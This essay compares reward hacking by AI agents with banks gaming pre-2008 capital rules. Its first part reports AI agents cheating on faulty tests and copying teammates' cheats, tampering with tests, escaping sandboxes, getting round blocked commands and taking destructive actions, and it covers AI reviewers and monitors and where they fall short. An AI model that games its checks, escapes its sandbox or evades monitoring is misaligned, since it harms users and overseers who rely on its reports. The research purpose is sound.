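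In other experiments, bad behaviour spread beyond the task a model was trained on. In 2025, Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, and it began to give immoral answers on unrelated subjects, such as tips for making money by theft. Brennan and colleagues mention a 2025 Anthropic study in which models that learned to exploit coding tests later misbehaved in unrelated safety tests. Astral Codex Ten suggests that a harmless explanation for the bad behaviour may limit how far it spreads. Evans and colleagues had found that a model could write insecure code for a user's cybersecurity class without becoming immoral in general. Hacker Opus may similarly have learned to treat cheating as part of passing its training. This guess fits both results, but the experiment with Hacker Opus did not rule out other explanations.

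If the finding holds for other models, it is reassuring for people who use a model for conversation or advice, but less so for people who give an agent work to do, because much ordinary work also has a visible grader. Software projects usually come with tests that new code must pass, and an agent that manages advertising may have a monthly target. The model's behavior depends on whether the situation looks graded to it, and a developer who removes the word "test" from the instructions may leave plenty of other signs of grading.

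The result resembles the goal misgeneralisation in CoinRun, where the agent relied on a feature that had coincided with reward in training. In Hacker Opus, that feature seems to be the presence of a grader. But the reward in CoinRun was correct, while the training of Hacker Opus rewarded cheating. Its developers would need to fix the training tasks and also show the model cases where a grader is present and cheating is still wrong.

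### How cheating spreads between agents

Most known cases of reward hacking in advanced systems were discovered only afterwards, and Çağatan and Zhao (2026) note in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* that controlled studies of those systems are impractical. In the Hugging Face incident, for example, so many agents joined after reading the message board that it seems to have influenced them. But the agents had similar tasks and nearly all ran on the same model, so they might have reached the same idea independently.

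Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested the effect of other agents' behaviour in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. He registered the design and his predictions before running each experiment, so he could not choose afterwards which comparison to report. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed. The instructions forbade agents to bypass the tests or write code that treated particular test inputs specially, and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent therefore either failed the test or reported it, while a cheating agent made its code pass, for instance by returning the expected wrong answer.

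In many of the experiments, agents could open a record of the code their teammates had submitted, usually labeled "accepted" or "rejected". The rates below come from several experiments with gpt-5.6-luna, the model Vaid used most.

| What the agent was told or could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the task | 7% |
| A statement that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
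| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat with the label "accepted" | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

The statement about acceptance only described how the system decided what to accept, and the instructions still prohibited cheating. Yet 30 of 68 agents that worked alone and had read the statement cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents that belonged to a team with an empty record and had not read it. Telling agents how their work will be scored can apparently be enough to make some of them break an explicit rule.

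A teammate's cheat could influence an agent by suggesting that the group tolerates cheating or by supplying a method that works. Vaid finds evidence for both. Agents copied the same cheat less often if the record showed that somebody had rejected it or reversed its acceptance, which suggests that approval matters. Only the label changed, so this is stronger evidence than the agents' own explanations, which often cited the earlier acceptance. But many agents copied cheats labelled as rejected, which suggests that having a working method matters too.

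An AI reviewer that reads every submission gives limited protection if other agents can still read the submissions it rejects. The reviewer in Vaid's experiment approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw those cheats also cheated. Vaid suggests removing rejected cheats from the record but has not tested this.

Warnings worked better, as long as they came early. When the record had no labels, 54 of 84 agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat, but only 18 of 84 did so if an honest agent had also posted a warning in the team's chat. Warnings were less effective when the record gave agents evidence that cheating was rewarded. In another experiment, 20 per cent of warned agents cheated when the cheat had no label, and 82 per cent did when the record labelled it as accepted.

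Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the code of six neighbours. He planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that always submitted honest work, and left all submissions unlabelled. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 per cent in three rounds, but when they posted warnings the share reached only 12 per cent. Across the networks, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

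It is less clear whether agents carry the habit to new work. In one experiment, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of agents that had not seen a cheat, even though the record for the second problem was empty. The difference largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. Those networks had no acceptance labels, which may explain why the results differ.

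Cheating varied widely by model. When the record contained one accepted cheat rather than none, cheating rose from 9 to 86 per cent for gpt-4.1 and from 17 to 58 per cent for gpt-5.6-terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats from teammates far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so the ranking of developers may depend on the model version and the task.

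Four fifths of Vaid's agents ran on one model, and he planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Every problem also contained a faulty test, so no agent could pass honestly. The experiments are good evidence that one agent's cheating can cause another's under these conditions, but they don't measure how often a team would start cheating on tasks it could solve.

### Laboratory tests and ordinary use

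Models from developers other than OpenAI also cheat in tests. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that when the developers of the Qwen models blocked certain actions, their agents tried to get round the block with other commands. Cheating rates varied widely in a comparison of leading models that the AI security company Gray Swan published in December 2026, according to a summary by the Bulgarian news site Fakti.bg. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of cases, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1 per cent, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9 per cent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent.

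The comparison uses only 25 scenarios. A rate of 0.8 per cent is less than one scenario in 25, so Gray Swan presumably ran each scenario several times. Repetition measures a model's behaviour in those scenarios more exactly but adds no new kinds of task. If all scenarios count equally, a model that always cheats in one and never in the others scores 4 per cent. The gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and the two Claude models could therefore come from a single scenario, but the gap between them and Grok 4.7 could not. A small set can also miss a fault. If a model cheats in one kind of task out of 20, 25 scenarios picked at random will miss that kind 28 per cent of the time.

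Tests may exaggerate how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use, because developers often run them without the usual safeguards. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI measured how readily a model compromised outside systems during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, this tendency could fall to less than 1 per cent of its original level when the model ran with the instructions and software of Codex, OpenAI's coding product. Codex can also use a second model to review risky actions, and this model would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in the runs OpenAI tested. OpenAI was testing its own product, but the results suggest that the rate of misbehaviour depends heavily on the setting as well as on the model.

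Tests can miss serious misconduct too. In 2026, Anthropic also had incidents in which agents escaped from their sandboxes to cheat on tasks. Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe and that it could not identify a single root cause. It has since added to its tests a misconfigured hacking task with no permitted solution, which resembles the conditions at OpenAI. This should help catch the same failure again, but such a test depends on the developer already having some idea of what provokes the misconduct.

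Evidence from everyday use is more reassuring but more limited. The pseudonymous writer Nostalgebraist regularly works with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable, which have often been reported to cheat on benchmarks. According to Astral Codex Ten, he has seen them be overconfident and invent facts, but never try to deceive him or hack a website. He distinguishes *reflexes*, such as an irritating writing style, from *goal-seeking*, in which a model works out a plan over many steps. In his view, reflexes carry over from training to ordinary use, while a plan such as the attack on Hugging Face appears only where it would help the model reach its goal. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, instead distinguishes training graders that a model can hack from those with looser criteria that it can only flatter. He suggests that models may treat human users like the second kind. If he is right, misconduct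 towards users would be subtler than on benchmarks, and one person's impression would be a poor way to detect it.

Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* lists a larger collection of 3,607 incidents that users described in public posts, mainly on sites for programmers and people interested in AI. A language model sorted the incidents into categories, and one incident can belong to several. It labelled 217 as reward hacking, 45 as tampering with tests and 622 as destructive actions. The largest category was overeagerness, with 1,566 incidents. About 79 per cent of all incidents caused negligible or minor harm, and 121 caused severe harm.

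These reports are unverified, and they can't be used to calculate a rate of misconduct because nobody knows how many sessions went well. People are more likely to write about an agent that deleted their files than about one that did what they asked, so a collection of posts makes misconduct look more common than it is. Reward hacking may be an exception, because a successful cheat looks like finished work. Suppose deletions and faked test results are equally common, but users notice nine out of ten deletions and only one out of ten faked results. If users report everything they notice, there will be nine times as many reports of deletions. The 6 per cent of incidents labelled as reward hacking is therefore a poor guide to how often agents do it.

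## Bank capital and risk targets before 2008

Nobody has a complete count of how often AI agents game their targets, but the record for banks is better. For two decades before the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, regulators gave banks explicit numerical targets. Banks reported their capital ratios, and researchers later compared those ratios with which banks failed.

Regulators wanted banks to survive losses. A bank pays for its loans and other assets mostly with borrowed money, including deposits. The rest of its funding is its *capital*, roughly the money that belongs to shareholders. If a bank has assets of 100 and capital of 5, it can lose 5 before it owes more than it owns. Nobody can observe beforehand whether a bank would survive a crisis, so regulators used the ratio of capital to assets as a proxy.

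### What regulators specified

The simplest version is the *leverage ratio*:

leverage ratio = capital / total assets.

US regulators first set numerical capital standards for all banks in 1981, according to *Risk-Based Capital Rules* (Kling, 2016), a chapter published by a policy centre that is critical of such rules. By 1985 the standard was 5.5 per cent of a bank's assets. The ratio's weakness is that a bank can replace safe assets with risky ones without needing more capital. After the American savings and loan crisis and the Latin American debt crisis, policymakers wanted a target that took risk into account.

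In 1988 the Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors from the leading economies, agreed on the rules now known as Basel I. They require that

risk-weighted capital ratio = capital / (w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + …) ≥ 8%,

where A₁, A₂ and so on are the amounts of each asset and w₁, w₂ and so on are their risk weights. In the United States, cash and government debt had a weight of zero. The weight was 20 per cent for securities of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two mortgage companies that the government sponsored, 50 per cent for ordinary home mortgages and 100 per cent for loans to companies. At least half of the capital had to be *Tier 1* capital, which is mainly shareholders' equity. The other half could include some kinds of long-term debt.

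Later rules changed who decided how risky an asset was.

| Rule | Where and when | Basis for the required capital |
|---|---|---|
| Basel I | Agreed internationally in 1988; phased in by the end of 1992 in the United States | Fixed weights for broad classes of assets |
| Market Risk Amendment | Agreed internationally in 1996 | Banks' own models, for assets they trade |
| Recourse Rule | United States, 2001 | Credit ratings, for securities backed by loans |
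| Basel II | Agreed internationally in 2004; planned for January 2007 in most countries | Credit ratings or banks' own models, for loans |

The United States, Japan and South Korea did not allow banks to use their own models under Basel II until after 2008 (Mariathasan and Merrouche, 2012, *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights. Evidence from 2007-10*). Most American banks were therefore still subject to Basel I and the Recourse Rule when the crisis began.

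Letting banks use their own models gave them some control over the target. *The dog and the frisbee* (Haldane and Madouros, 2012), a speech by two Bank of England officials, describes the resulting regime as "self-calibrating". Under one version of Basel II, a bank estimates the probability that a borrower will default within a year, and a formula converts this estimate into a capital requirement. Aikman, Galesic and colleagues (2014) reproduce the formula in *Taking uncertainty seriously*. For a company loan of 100 that runs for two and a half years and would lose 45 per cent of its value in a default, the formula requires capital of about 7.4 if the bank estimates the probability at 1 per cent, and about 5.6 if it estimates 0.5 per cent. Basel II offered lower requirements to banks that used their own models because regulators wanted banks to measure risk better.

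### How a safer weight could leave less protection

The Recourse Rule mattered because of *securitisation*, in which a firm collects thousands of loans and sells investors the right to the payments. The firm usually divides this right into *tranches*. The junior tranches absorb the first losses, and the senior tranche loses money only after losses have used up the junior ones. Under the rule, a tranche rated AAA or AA, the two highest ratings, had a weight of 20 per cent. The weight was 50 per cent for A, 100 per cent for BBB and 200 per cent for BB.

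The table compares three banks that each hold exactly the minimum capital.

| | 100 of mortgages | 100 of top-rated tranches | 250 of top-rated tranches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk weight | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| Risk-weighted assets | 50 | 20 | 50 |
| Minimum capital (8%) | 4 | 1.6 | 4 |
| Leverage ratio | 4% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Capital left after a 2% loss | 2 | −0.4 | −1 |

All three banks have a risk-weighted capital ratio of 8 per cent. A bank with capital of 4 can hold two and a half times as many assets if it holds tranches instead of mortgages, so its shareholders can earn more from each unit of capital. But a loss of 2 per cent of assets uses up half the first bank's capital and makes the other two insolvent.

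The lower weight made sense if the ratings were right, because the junior tranches absorb losses on the mortgages before the senior tranche does. Suppose that mortgages worth 100 in total are split equally among ten regions, and that each region has a 5 per cent chance of a slump in which its mortgages lose 40 per cent of their value. The expected loss on the mortgages is 2 per cent, whether the regions slump independently or all together. The junior tranches absorb the first 20 of losses, so the senior tranche, worth 80, loses money only if at least six regions slump. The probability of this is less than one in 300,000 if slumps are independent. If all the regions slump together, it is one in 20, and the senior tranche then loses a quarter of its value.

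According to Kling, regulators, investors and rating agencies widely assumed that any fall in house prices would stay local. He adds that the agencies had a reason to give generous ratings, because they competed for business from the firms that assembled the securities. The risk weight was a proxy for a tranche's risk, and it depended on the rating. The rating was itself a proxy, based on a statistical model. An error in the model could therefore make the capital requirement wrong even when every bank complied with the rule.

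### Value-at-risk

For assets that banks trade, regulators relied on *value-at-risk*, the loss that a portfolio will not exceed with a given probability over a given period. If L is the loss, the 99 per cent value-at-risk is the smallest number x for which

P(L ≤ x) ≥ 0.99.

The rules used a probability of 99 per cent and a period of ten days. *The Emperor has no Clothes* (Daníelsson, 2001) set out several faults in this measure before the crisis, including that it ignores the size of the losses in the worst 1 per cent of cases.

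Suppose a bank's position gains 1 with a probability of 99.2 per cent and loses 100 with a probability of 0.8 per cent. The 99 per cent value-at-risk shows no loss, because the bank makes money more than 99 per cent of the time. It would also show none if the possible loss were 10,000. If the probability of losing 100 rises to 2 per cent, value-at-risk jumps to 100. An alternative measure, *expected shortfall*, is the average loss in the worst 1 per cent of cases. It rises from 79.8 to 100, so it shows the danger at both probabilities.

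A bank also has to estimate the probability, often from few observations. Daníelsson writes that the rules required at least 250 days of data and that most supervisors did not allow more. If the position's true probability of loss is 2 per cent a day, about one in eight samples of 250 independent days will contain two or fewer losses. A bank that estimated the probability by counting the losses in such a sample would get 0.8 per cent or less and report no loss.

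Value-at-risk can even discourage a bank from spreading its risks. If a bank replaces the first position with two independent ones, each half the size, the probability that at least one goes wrong is about 1.6 per cent. The 99 per cent value-at-risk therefore rises from no loss to 49.5, although the chance of losing the full 100 has almost disappeared. Daníelsson gives a similar example with 100 bonds.

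He also shows that a bank can deliberately lower its reported value-at-risk by using options, which are contracts that pay out if a price crosses some level. The bank protects itself against moderate losses in exchange for larger losses in extreme cases. This strategy breaks no rules, and it improves the reported number even though the bank's expected profit falls and its possible losses grow.

The measure was unreliable even when nobody manipulated it. Daníelsson tested common models on shares, bonds, currencies and commodities, mostly with data from the 1990s, by counting how often actual losses exceeded the forecast. With the most widely used type of model, they did so between 0.37 and 2.18 times as often as they should have. Even an accurate one-day forecast at the 99 per cent level should be exceeded about two and a half times a year, so it gives little information about the rare losses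 that bankrupt a bank.

Daníelsson's deeper objection is that using risk models changes the risk. A bank whose model shows higher risk may sell assets, and prices fall further if many banks have similar models and sell the same assets. He believes this happened in the Russian crisis of 1998, when sharp rises in volatility pushed many institutions past their risk limits at once. His corollary to Goodhart's law is that "a risk model breaks down when used for regulatory purposes." But he also describes the stock market crash of 1987, when many investors followed the same automatic selling strategy and regulation played no direct role. Similar models can therefore cause a rush to sell whether or not a regulator requires them.

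Risk models can also fail when nobody changes their behavior in response to them. Aikman and colleagues simulated a portfolio of company loans, using records of bond defaults from 1920 to 2011, and calculated the capital that different rules would require. Their simplified version of the Basel II approach estimated the probability of default from the previous five years. It was meant to leave a bank short of capital once in 1,000 years, but did so about ten times as often, because requirements fell during long calm periods and were too low when defaults returned. The fixed weights of Basel I never left the bank short, partly because they required more capital. But another simple set of fixed weights still did better than the Basel II approach after the researchers scaled it down to require the same amount of capital on average.

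The banks in this simulation could not choose assets to suit the rules, so the failure came entirely from learning about rare events in a calm period. The test puts Basel II at a disadvantage, though, because it leaves out a minimum default probability that the real rules impose. Adding that minimum improved the results considerably for the safer loans. So did using more data, and the approach met its target with about 20 years of data.

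### When lenders changed and the model did not

The best evidence that a change in behaviour broke a risk model comes from American subprime mortgages, which are loans to people with weak credit records. *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2009) distinguishes hard information about a borrower, which others can check, from soft information, which a loan officer learns but cannot prove to an outsider. A credit score is hard information, and the likelihood that the borrower will soon lose a job is soft. Soft information takes time to collect. A lender that keeps its loans has a reason to collect it, but a lender that sells them does not, because buyers cannot verify it and will not pay for it.

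Suppose 100 applicants have the same credit score. Eighty of them have a 5 per cent chance of default and the other 20 have a 30 per cent chance, but only an interview can tell them apart. A lender that interviews everyone and rejects the risky 20 has a default rate of 5 per cent, and a model fitted to its loans will predict that rate for anyone with this score. If the lender then stops interviewing and accepts everyone, the default rate at that score rises to 10 per cent. This is a concept shift, and it makes the model's prediction too low.

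Rajan and colleagues looked for this effect in securitised subprime mortgages from 1997 to 2006, when the share of loans that lenders sold grew greatly. They first measured how much of the variation in interest rates was explained by two pieces of hard information, the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. The proportion rose from 3 per cent in 1997 to almost 50 per cent in 2006, which suggests that lenders were considering other information less and less.

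They then fitted a default model to loans from 1997 to 2000, when securitisation was less common, and applied it to later loans. The model predicted too few defaults, and the error grew as securitisation increased. The errors were largest for borrowers with low credit scores and for loans that were large relative to the home's value, where soft information should matter most. They were smaller for loans with full documents on the borrower's job, income and assets. As a check, the researchers fitted a model to part of the earlier period and used it to predict defaults on loans from 1999 and 2000. Its errors averaged close to zero.

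Falling house prices alone do not explain the model's errors, because it already predicted too few defaults for loans made between 2001 and 2004, while prices were rising. In a stricter test, Rajan and colleagues kept refitting the model to recent loans and added the change in house prices in the borrower's state over the two years after the loan, but about half of the error remained.

That half is an imprecise measure of securitisation's effect. State averages miss local slumps, and borrowers with low scores and large loans are also those hurt most by a fall in house prices, so both explanations partly fit the pattern of errors. Other things also changed over these years, including the kinds of loan on offer. The results for 2001 to 2004 and for documented loans are harder to explain by house prices alone.

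The rating agencies used models of this type. In November 2007 Standard & Poor's adjusted its model so that predicted defaults on loans without documents rose by about 60 per cent. By then, such models had influenced the ratings of securities that banks held, and therefore how much capital those banks needed.

### Responses to the rules and the fall in house prices

Lenders that stopped interviewing borrowers were responding to what investors would pay for, and they would have had the same reason to stop without any government capital requirement. But the capital rules let banks hold less capital against highly rated tranches, which may have increased the demand for loans to put into them. Kling argues that the Recourse Rule stimulated very rapid growth in mortgage securities issued by private firms. He explains the incentive clearly, but he infers the rule's effect mainly from that incentive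 and the growth that followed, without comparing banks that faced the rule with investors that did not.

Mariathasan and Merrouche used banks' accounts to calculate each bank's average risk weight, which is its risk-weighted assets divided by its total assets. Among listed banks that later failed or needed a rescue, this average fell by 10 to 15 percentage points from about 80 per cent, mostly in 2004, the year the Basel Committee published Basel II. Among the other banks it stayed at around 60 per cent. The kinds of loans the weaker banks held had not changed enough to explain the fall, so Mariathasan and Merrouche suspect that these banks used their internal models to make their assets look safer.

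The dates are a problem for this explanation. Most countries did not plan to apply Basel II until January 2007, and Aikman and colleagues state that the capital ratios for the end of 2005 and 2006 were still on the Basel I basis. A bank could not lower its reported weights in 2004 by using Basel II's internal models, because they did not yet count. Under Basel I, it could lower them by moving into assets with low weights, or by arranging guarantees that reduced the requirement. Mariathasan and Merrouche cite work by Viral Acharya and others that found guarantees of this kind. The fall in average weights is therefore reasonable evidence that weaker banks adapted to the target, but less convincing evidence that they did so by manipulating internal models.

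The fall in house prices differed from the banks' response to the capital rules because no bank caused it in order to improve its ratio. Many subprime borrowers could not afford their payments and could avoid default only by refinancing a home that had gained value. When prices stopped rising, they could no longer refinance. The two changes were partly connected, since easy credit had helped to push prices up. The fall in prices determined how much a bank lost on its mortgage assets, and whether it could survive that loss depended on how it had responded to the rules.

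The capital rules also made things worse once losses had begun. If the bank with 250 of top-rated tranches and capital of 4 loses 1, its capital drops to 3 and its ratio to about 6 per cent. It may then hold only 187.5 of tranches, so unless it can raise new capital it has to sell 61.5, about a quarter of what it has left. This rule made sense for one bank in trouble, but many banks had to follow it at once. Kling reports that the resulting pressure to sell mortgage securities lowered prices and weakened other institutions that held them.

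### Which ratio predicted failure

If the risk weights measured risk well, banks with low risk-weighted ratios should have failed more often, and the leverage ratio should have predicted failure less well than the risk-weighted ratio. Several studies have tested this, including Yang's *Predicting bank failures* (2016). Most of them count a bank as failed if it needed a government rescue.

| Study | Banks | Failures | Better predictor |
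|---|---|---|---|
| Haldane and Madouros | About 100 worldwide with assets over $100 billion | 37 | Leverage ratio |
| Haldane and Madouros | 8,500 in the United States, mostly small | 442 | Risk-weighted ratio |
| Aikman and colleagues | 116 large banks in 25 countries | 42 | Leverage ratio |
| Yang | Large and smaller banks, 2008 to 2012 | 417 | Leverage ratio for large banks; both matter for smaller ones |
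| Mariathasan and Merrouche | 589 in 16 countries | 178 | Depends on the year and the rules |

Among the large banks that Haldane and Madouros studied, those that failed had leverage ratios 1.2 percentage points lower on average than those that survived, but the two groups' risk-weighted ratios did not differ significantly. Aikman and colleagues found the same pattern, with a median leverage ratio of 3.5 per cent for failed banks and 4.7 per cent for survivors. The median risk-weighted ratios were closer, at 7.9 and 8.3 per cent. These two results are not independent, because Haldane and Madouros's speech used preliminary findings from the same research project.

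The leverage ratio was still far from a reliable warning. Aikman and colleagues found that a cut-off of 4.15 per cent best separated failures from survivors. It identified about 31 of the 42 failures (74 per cent) but also flagged about 26 of the 74 survivors (35 per cent). They chose the cut-off using these same banks, so it would probably do worse in another crisis. The cut-off would have flagged the Swiss bank UBS, which had a leverage ratio of 1.7 per cent, but not the American bank Wachovia, which had a ratio of 5.6 per cent and particularly large subprime exposures.

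Small American banks show the opposite pattern. Haldane and Madouros found that these banks' risk-weighted ratios were statistically significant predictors of failure and their leverage ratios were not. They suggest that, because American banks already had to meet a minimum leverage ratio, some may have met it while choosing riskier assets, which an unweighted measure cannot detect. Or, they suggest, risk weights may work better for small banks because their assets are easier to assess.

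Evidence from large American banks can help decide between these explanations, because these banks had to meet a leverage ratio but also held complicated assets. Aikman and colleagues report that the leverage ratio predicted failure less well for the American banks in their sample than for the others. This favours the first explanation, that a ratio loses some of its value as a warning when banks have to meet it. The evidence is thin, since the sample contains only 116 banks in all. Yang also found that both ratios matter for smaller banks, which suggests that the leverage ratio's failure among small banks in the speech may not be a general rule.

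Mariathasan and Merrouche tested how well a bank's leverage ratio and its average risk weight (not its risk-weighted capital ratio) predicted failure. For banks in countries that adopted Basel II early, a high average risk weight at the end of 2005, when few people expected a crisis, predicted later failure, and the leverage ratio did not. With figures from the end of 2006, when the danger was more visible, the leverage ratio predicted failure and the average risk weight no longer did. In the United States, Japan and South Korea, both measures helped predict failure in both years. Mariathasan and Merrouche conclude that risk weights are informative in calm times, but that banks distort them when under strain.

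This would be an important result, because the measure would fail just when regulators needed it. But "low" and "high" crisis risk here are only two dates a year apart, and if Aikman and colleagues are right about the reporting basis, banks were not reporting under Basel II on either date. The data also look inconsistent. Mariathasan and Merrouche give an average risk weight of about 30 per cent for 2005 and 60 per cent for 2006, but their quarterly figures for listed banks show no such doubling. The main finding depends on the difference between those two years. The finding that the leverage ratio did better among large banks has broader support.

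### Causes outside the targets

A bank can fail while it still has capital if its lenders want their money back faster than it can sell its assets. Before 2008 many banks depended on *wholesale funding*, which comes from other financial firms and capital markets instead of ordinary depositors and can disappear quickly. In the study by Aikman and colleagues, a cut-off of $177 billion in wholesale funding separated failed banks from survivors as well as the leverage ratio did. This partly reflects size, since larger banks have more wholesale funding. The ratio of loans to deposits from ordinary customers, which does not depend on size in the same way, did almost as well. None of the capital ratios measures the danger of losing funding, so correct risk weights would not have removed it.

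The overall capital requirement was also low. Haldane and Madouros estimate that the world's largest banks would have needed a leverage ratio above 7 per cent to guard against failure in this crisis. The median ratio in Aikman and colleagues' sample was about 4.2 per cent. Many of these banks would have had too little capital even if the risk weights had ranked every asset correctly, because regulators required too little. Later reforms raised the requirements and added an international leverage ratio.

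Banks had reasons to borrow heavily that were unrelated to how regulators measured capital. Kling lists three: tax systems that favour debt over equity, deposit insurance that makes depositors indifferent to a bank's risks, and the expectation that governments will rescue large banks. Capital rules were partly an attempt to offset these incentives. Banks might have held even less capital without the rules, so the bank failures that occurred under them do not show that the rules did more harm than good.

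The failures also came at different times in different countries. In Mariathasan and Merrouche's data, 84 per cent of American bank failures and rescues took place in 2008, all the Greek ones in 2009 and 91 per cent of the Spanish ones in 2010. The American rule on mortgage tranches cannot directly explain the later cases, many of which involved small Spanish savings banks.

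## How far the comparison between banks and AI agents holds

Capital rules and reward functions both set a target using a proxy, and the bank or agent then looks for the easiest way to meet it. The table pairs the corresponding parts of the two cases and lists the mechanism each pair illustrates.

| Banks | AI agents | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Designer | Omission: the target covers only part of the intended goal, as capital ratios left out the danger of losing funding |
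| Bank | Agent | Adversarial effect: whoever faces the target looks for weaknesses in it |
| Risk-weighted capital ratio | Reward | Extremal effect: the proxy works in the ordinary range and fails outside it, as the low weight for top-rated tranches did |
| Calm years | Training conditions | Missing evidence: good and bad policies get similar results, so the data cannot separate them |
| Crisis | Deployment | Distribution shift: conditions change and the earlier results stop being a guide |

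A crisis corresponds more closely to using an agent in conditions that training did not cover than to deployment in general, because most use of an agent is routine. Banks also help cause crises, so a crisis is more like the cleared forest in the tree-chopping experiment than the arrival of COVID-19 in hospitals.

Goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent learns the wrong goal even though the specified objective was correct, has no good counterpart in banking, because banks did not learn their goals from capital ratios. The nearest case is a risk model fitted to data from calm years, which predicts that slumps will stay local, but such a model only makes predictions and does not pursue a goal. We can therefore learn something about badly chosen targets from the history of bank regulation, but very little about goal misgeneralisation.

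### A predictor and the people who adjust to it

Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart’s Law and Machine Learning*, put the match between bank and agent into mathematical form. The second author is the Goodhart of Goodhart's law. In their model, a statistician has clean records of people who had no reason to alter anything. She fits a linear formula to them,

prediction = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …,

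and publishes it. Later applicants want a high prediction, and each can change an input from x to x + a. In the simplest version this costs (c/2)a², where c is known and is the same for everyone. The change affects the prediction but not the true outcome.

An applicant chooses how much to raise an input, a, to maximise βa − (c/2)a², where β is the input's slope. The first term is the gain in the prediction and the second is the cost of raising the input. The best choice is a = β/c, which makes the prediction too high by β²/c. With several inputs, the prediction is too high by the sum of β²/c over all of them. For example, if there is a single input with a slope of 2 and c is 4, every applicant raises the input by 0.5 at a cost of 0.5, and every prediction is too high by 1.

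The statistician can correct this by lowering the constant β₀ by 1. Predictions are then as accurate as they were on the clean data, but applicants still have the same reason to alter the input. Anyone who stops saves 0.5 but lowers their own prediction by 1, so they all keep altering it even though none of them benefits.

The right correction depends on the form of the cost. For financial statements, Hennessy and Goodhart suggest that the cost may depend on the percentage by which someone inflates a figure. With the same numbers, each applicant then inflates the input by 50 per cent, so the bias is larger for people with larger inputs and the statistician has to lower the slope instead. A slope of about 1.46 works, because people then inflate the input by 37 per cent and 1.46 × 1.37 is about 2. They also propose a general procedure. For each candidate formula, the statistician calculates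 how the people in the clean data would have responded to it, alters the data accordingly, and keeps the formula that best fits its altered data.

Hennessy and Goodhart note that standard cross-validation, which checks a model on data held back from the same clean records, does not detect the bias. A developer who tests an agent only on situations like those in training has the same problem.

The correction depends on knowing c. For people, c can sometimes be estimated from data, as in a related model by Björkegren and colleagues. Estimating it is harder for an agent whose abilities are growing, and halving c doubles the bias. An exploit may also take great effort to discover and almost none to repeat, which doesn't fit a smooth cost curve.

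The correction also assumes that altering the input costs everyone the same. Suppose c is 4 for half the applicants and the other half cannot alter the input at all. The average bias is 0.5, so the statistician subtracts 0.5 from every prediction. People who altered the input then score 0.5 too high, and the others score 0.5 too low. Hennessy and Goodhart cite work by Frankel and Kartik in which such differences make it impossible to remove the bias completely.

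For banks, the weakest assumption is that alterations don't change the outcome. Moving from mortgages into top-rated tranches made a bank more fragile, so a correction that assumed the move was harmless would have been too small.

### Where banks differ from agents

Bank owners wanted profit before any regulator set a target, and the capital ratio only limited how they could pursue it. An agent trained from scratch has no such prior aim. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) draw this distinction in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* but argue that it matters less once training has begun. From then on the agent acts on its stated reward, and wherever that reward differs from what people value, the agent and people are in conflict much as a bank and its regulator are. The distinction still affects the remedy, because a bank freed from a bad target goes on seeking profit, whereas correcting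 a bad reward before training removes the cause of the agent's behaviour. This correction helps less when the designer starts from a model that has already learned to cheat.

Banks' aims also change in a crisis. Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, write that financial institutions maximise profit on perhaps 999 days out of a thousand and try to survive on the other one. The rush to sell on that day causes much of the damage. An agent may meet new conditions after training without its aim changing, so this part of the comparison doesn't hold for agents in general.

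A bank only has to meet a minimum capital ratio, while the CoastRunners agent gained from every extra point. But a bank at its minimum is still maximising profit, so it has a strong reason to look for assets whose risk weights are too low. Many current agents also face a pass mark, and the agents in Vaid's experiments cheated to reach one. A minimum removes the reason to go far beyond the target, but agents still have a reason to cheat when meeting it honestly is difficult or impossible.

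Banks can also try to change the target. *Banking, housing finance groups urge Basel III capital rule changes* (Wolak, 2026) reports that in June 2026 banking and housing groups pressed for changes to the proposed American capital rules, including a start date no earlier than 2028. A pending lawsuit makes the more serious but unproven accusation that the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, secretly met the heads of large banks to manipulate the rules. The Federal Reserve has asked the judge to dismiss the suit because the rules are not final, according to *Fed Says Better Markets' Capital Rule Bias Suit Is Premature* (Perera, 2026).

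A bank that lobbies to change a risk weight and an agent that tampers with its grader both change their targets. But lobbying is usually lawful and can be useful, since the bank may know that the risk weight is wrong, while a designer has no reason to accept tampering as advice. The comparison holds better for competition. A bank that holds more capital than its rivals may lose business to them, so the pressure to hold less persists even if its managers dislike it. Training puts similar pressure on an agent by weakening lower-scoring behaviour, whether or not the agent represents the score as a goal.

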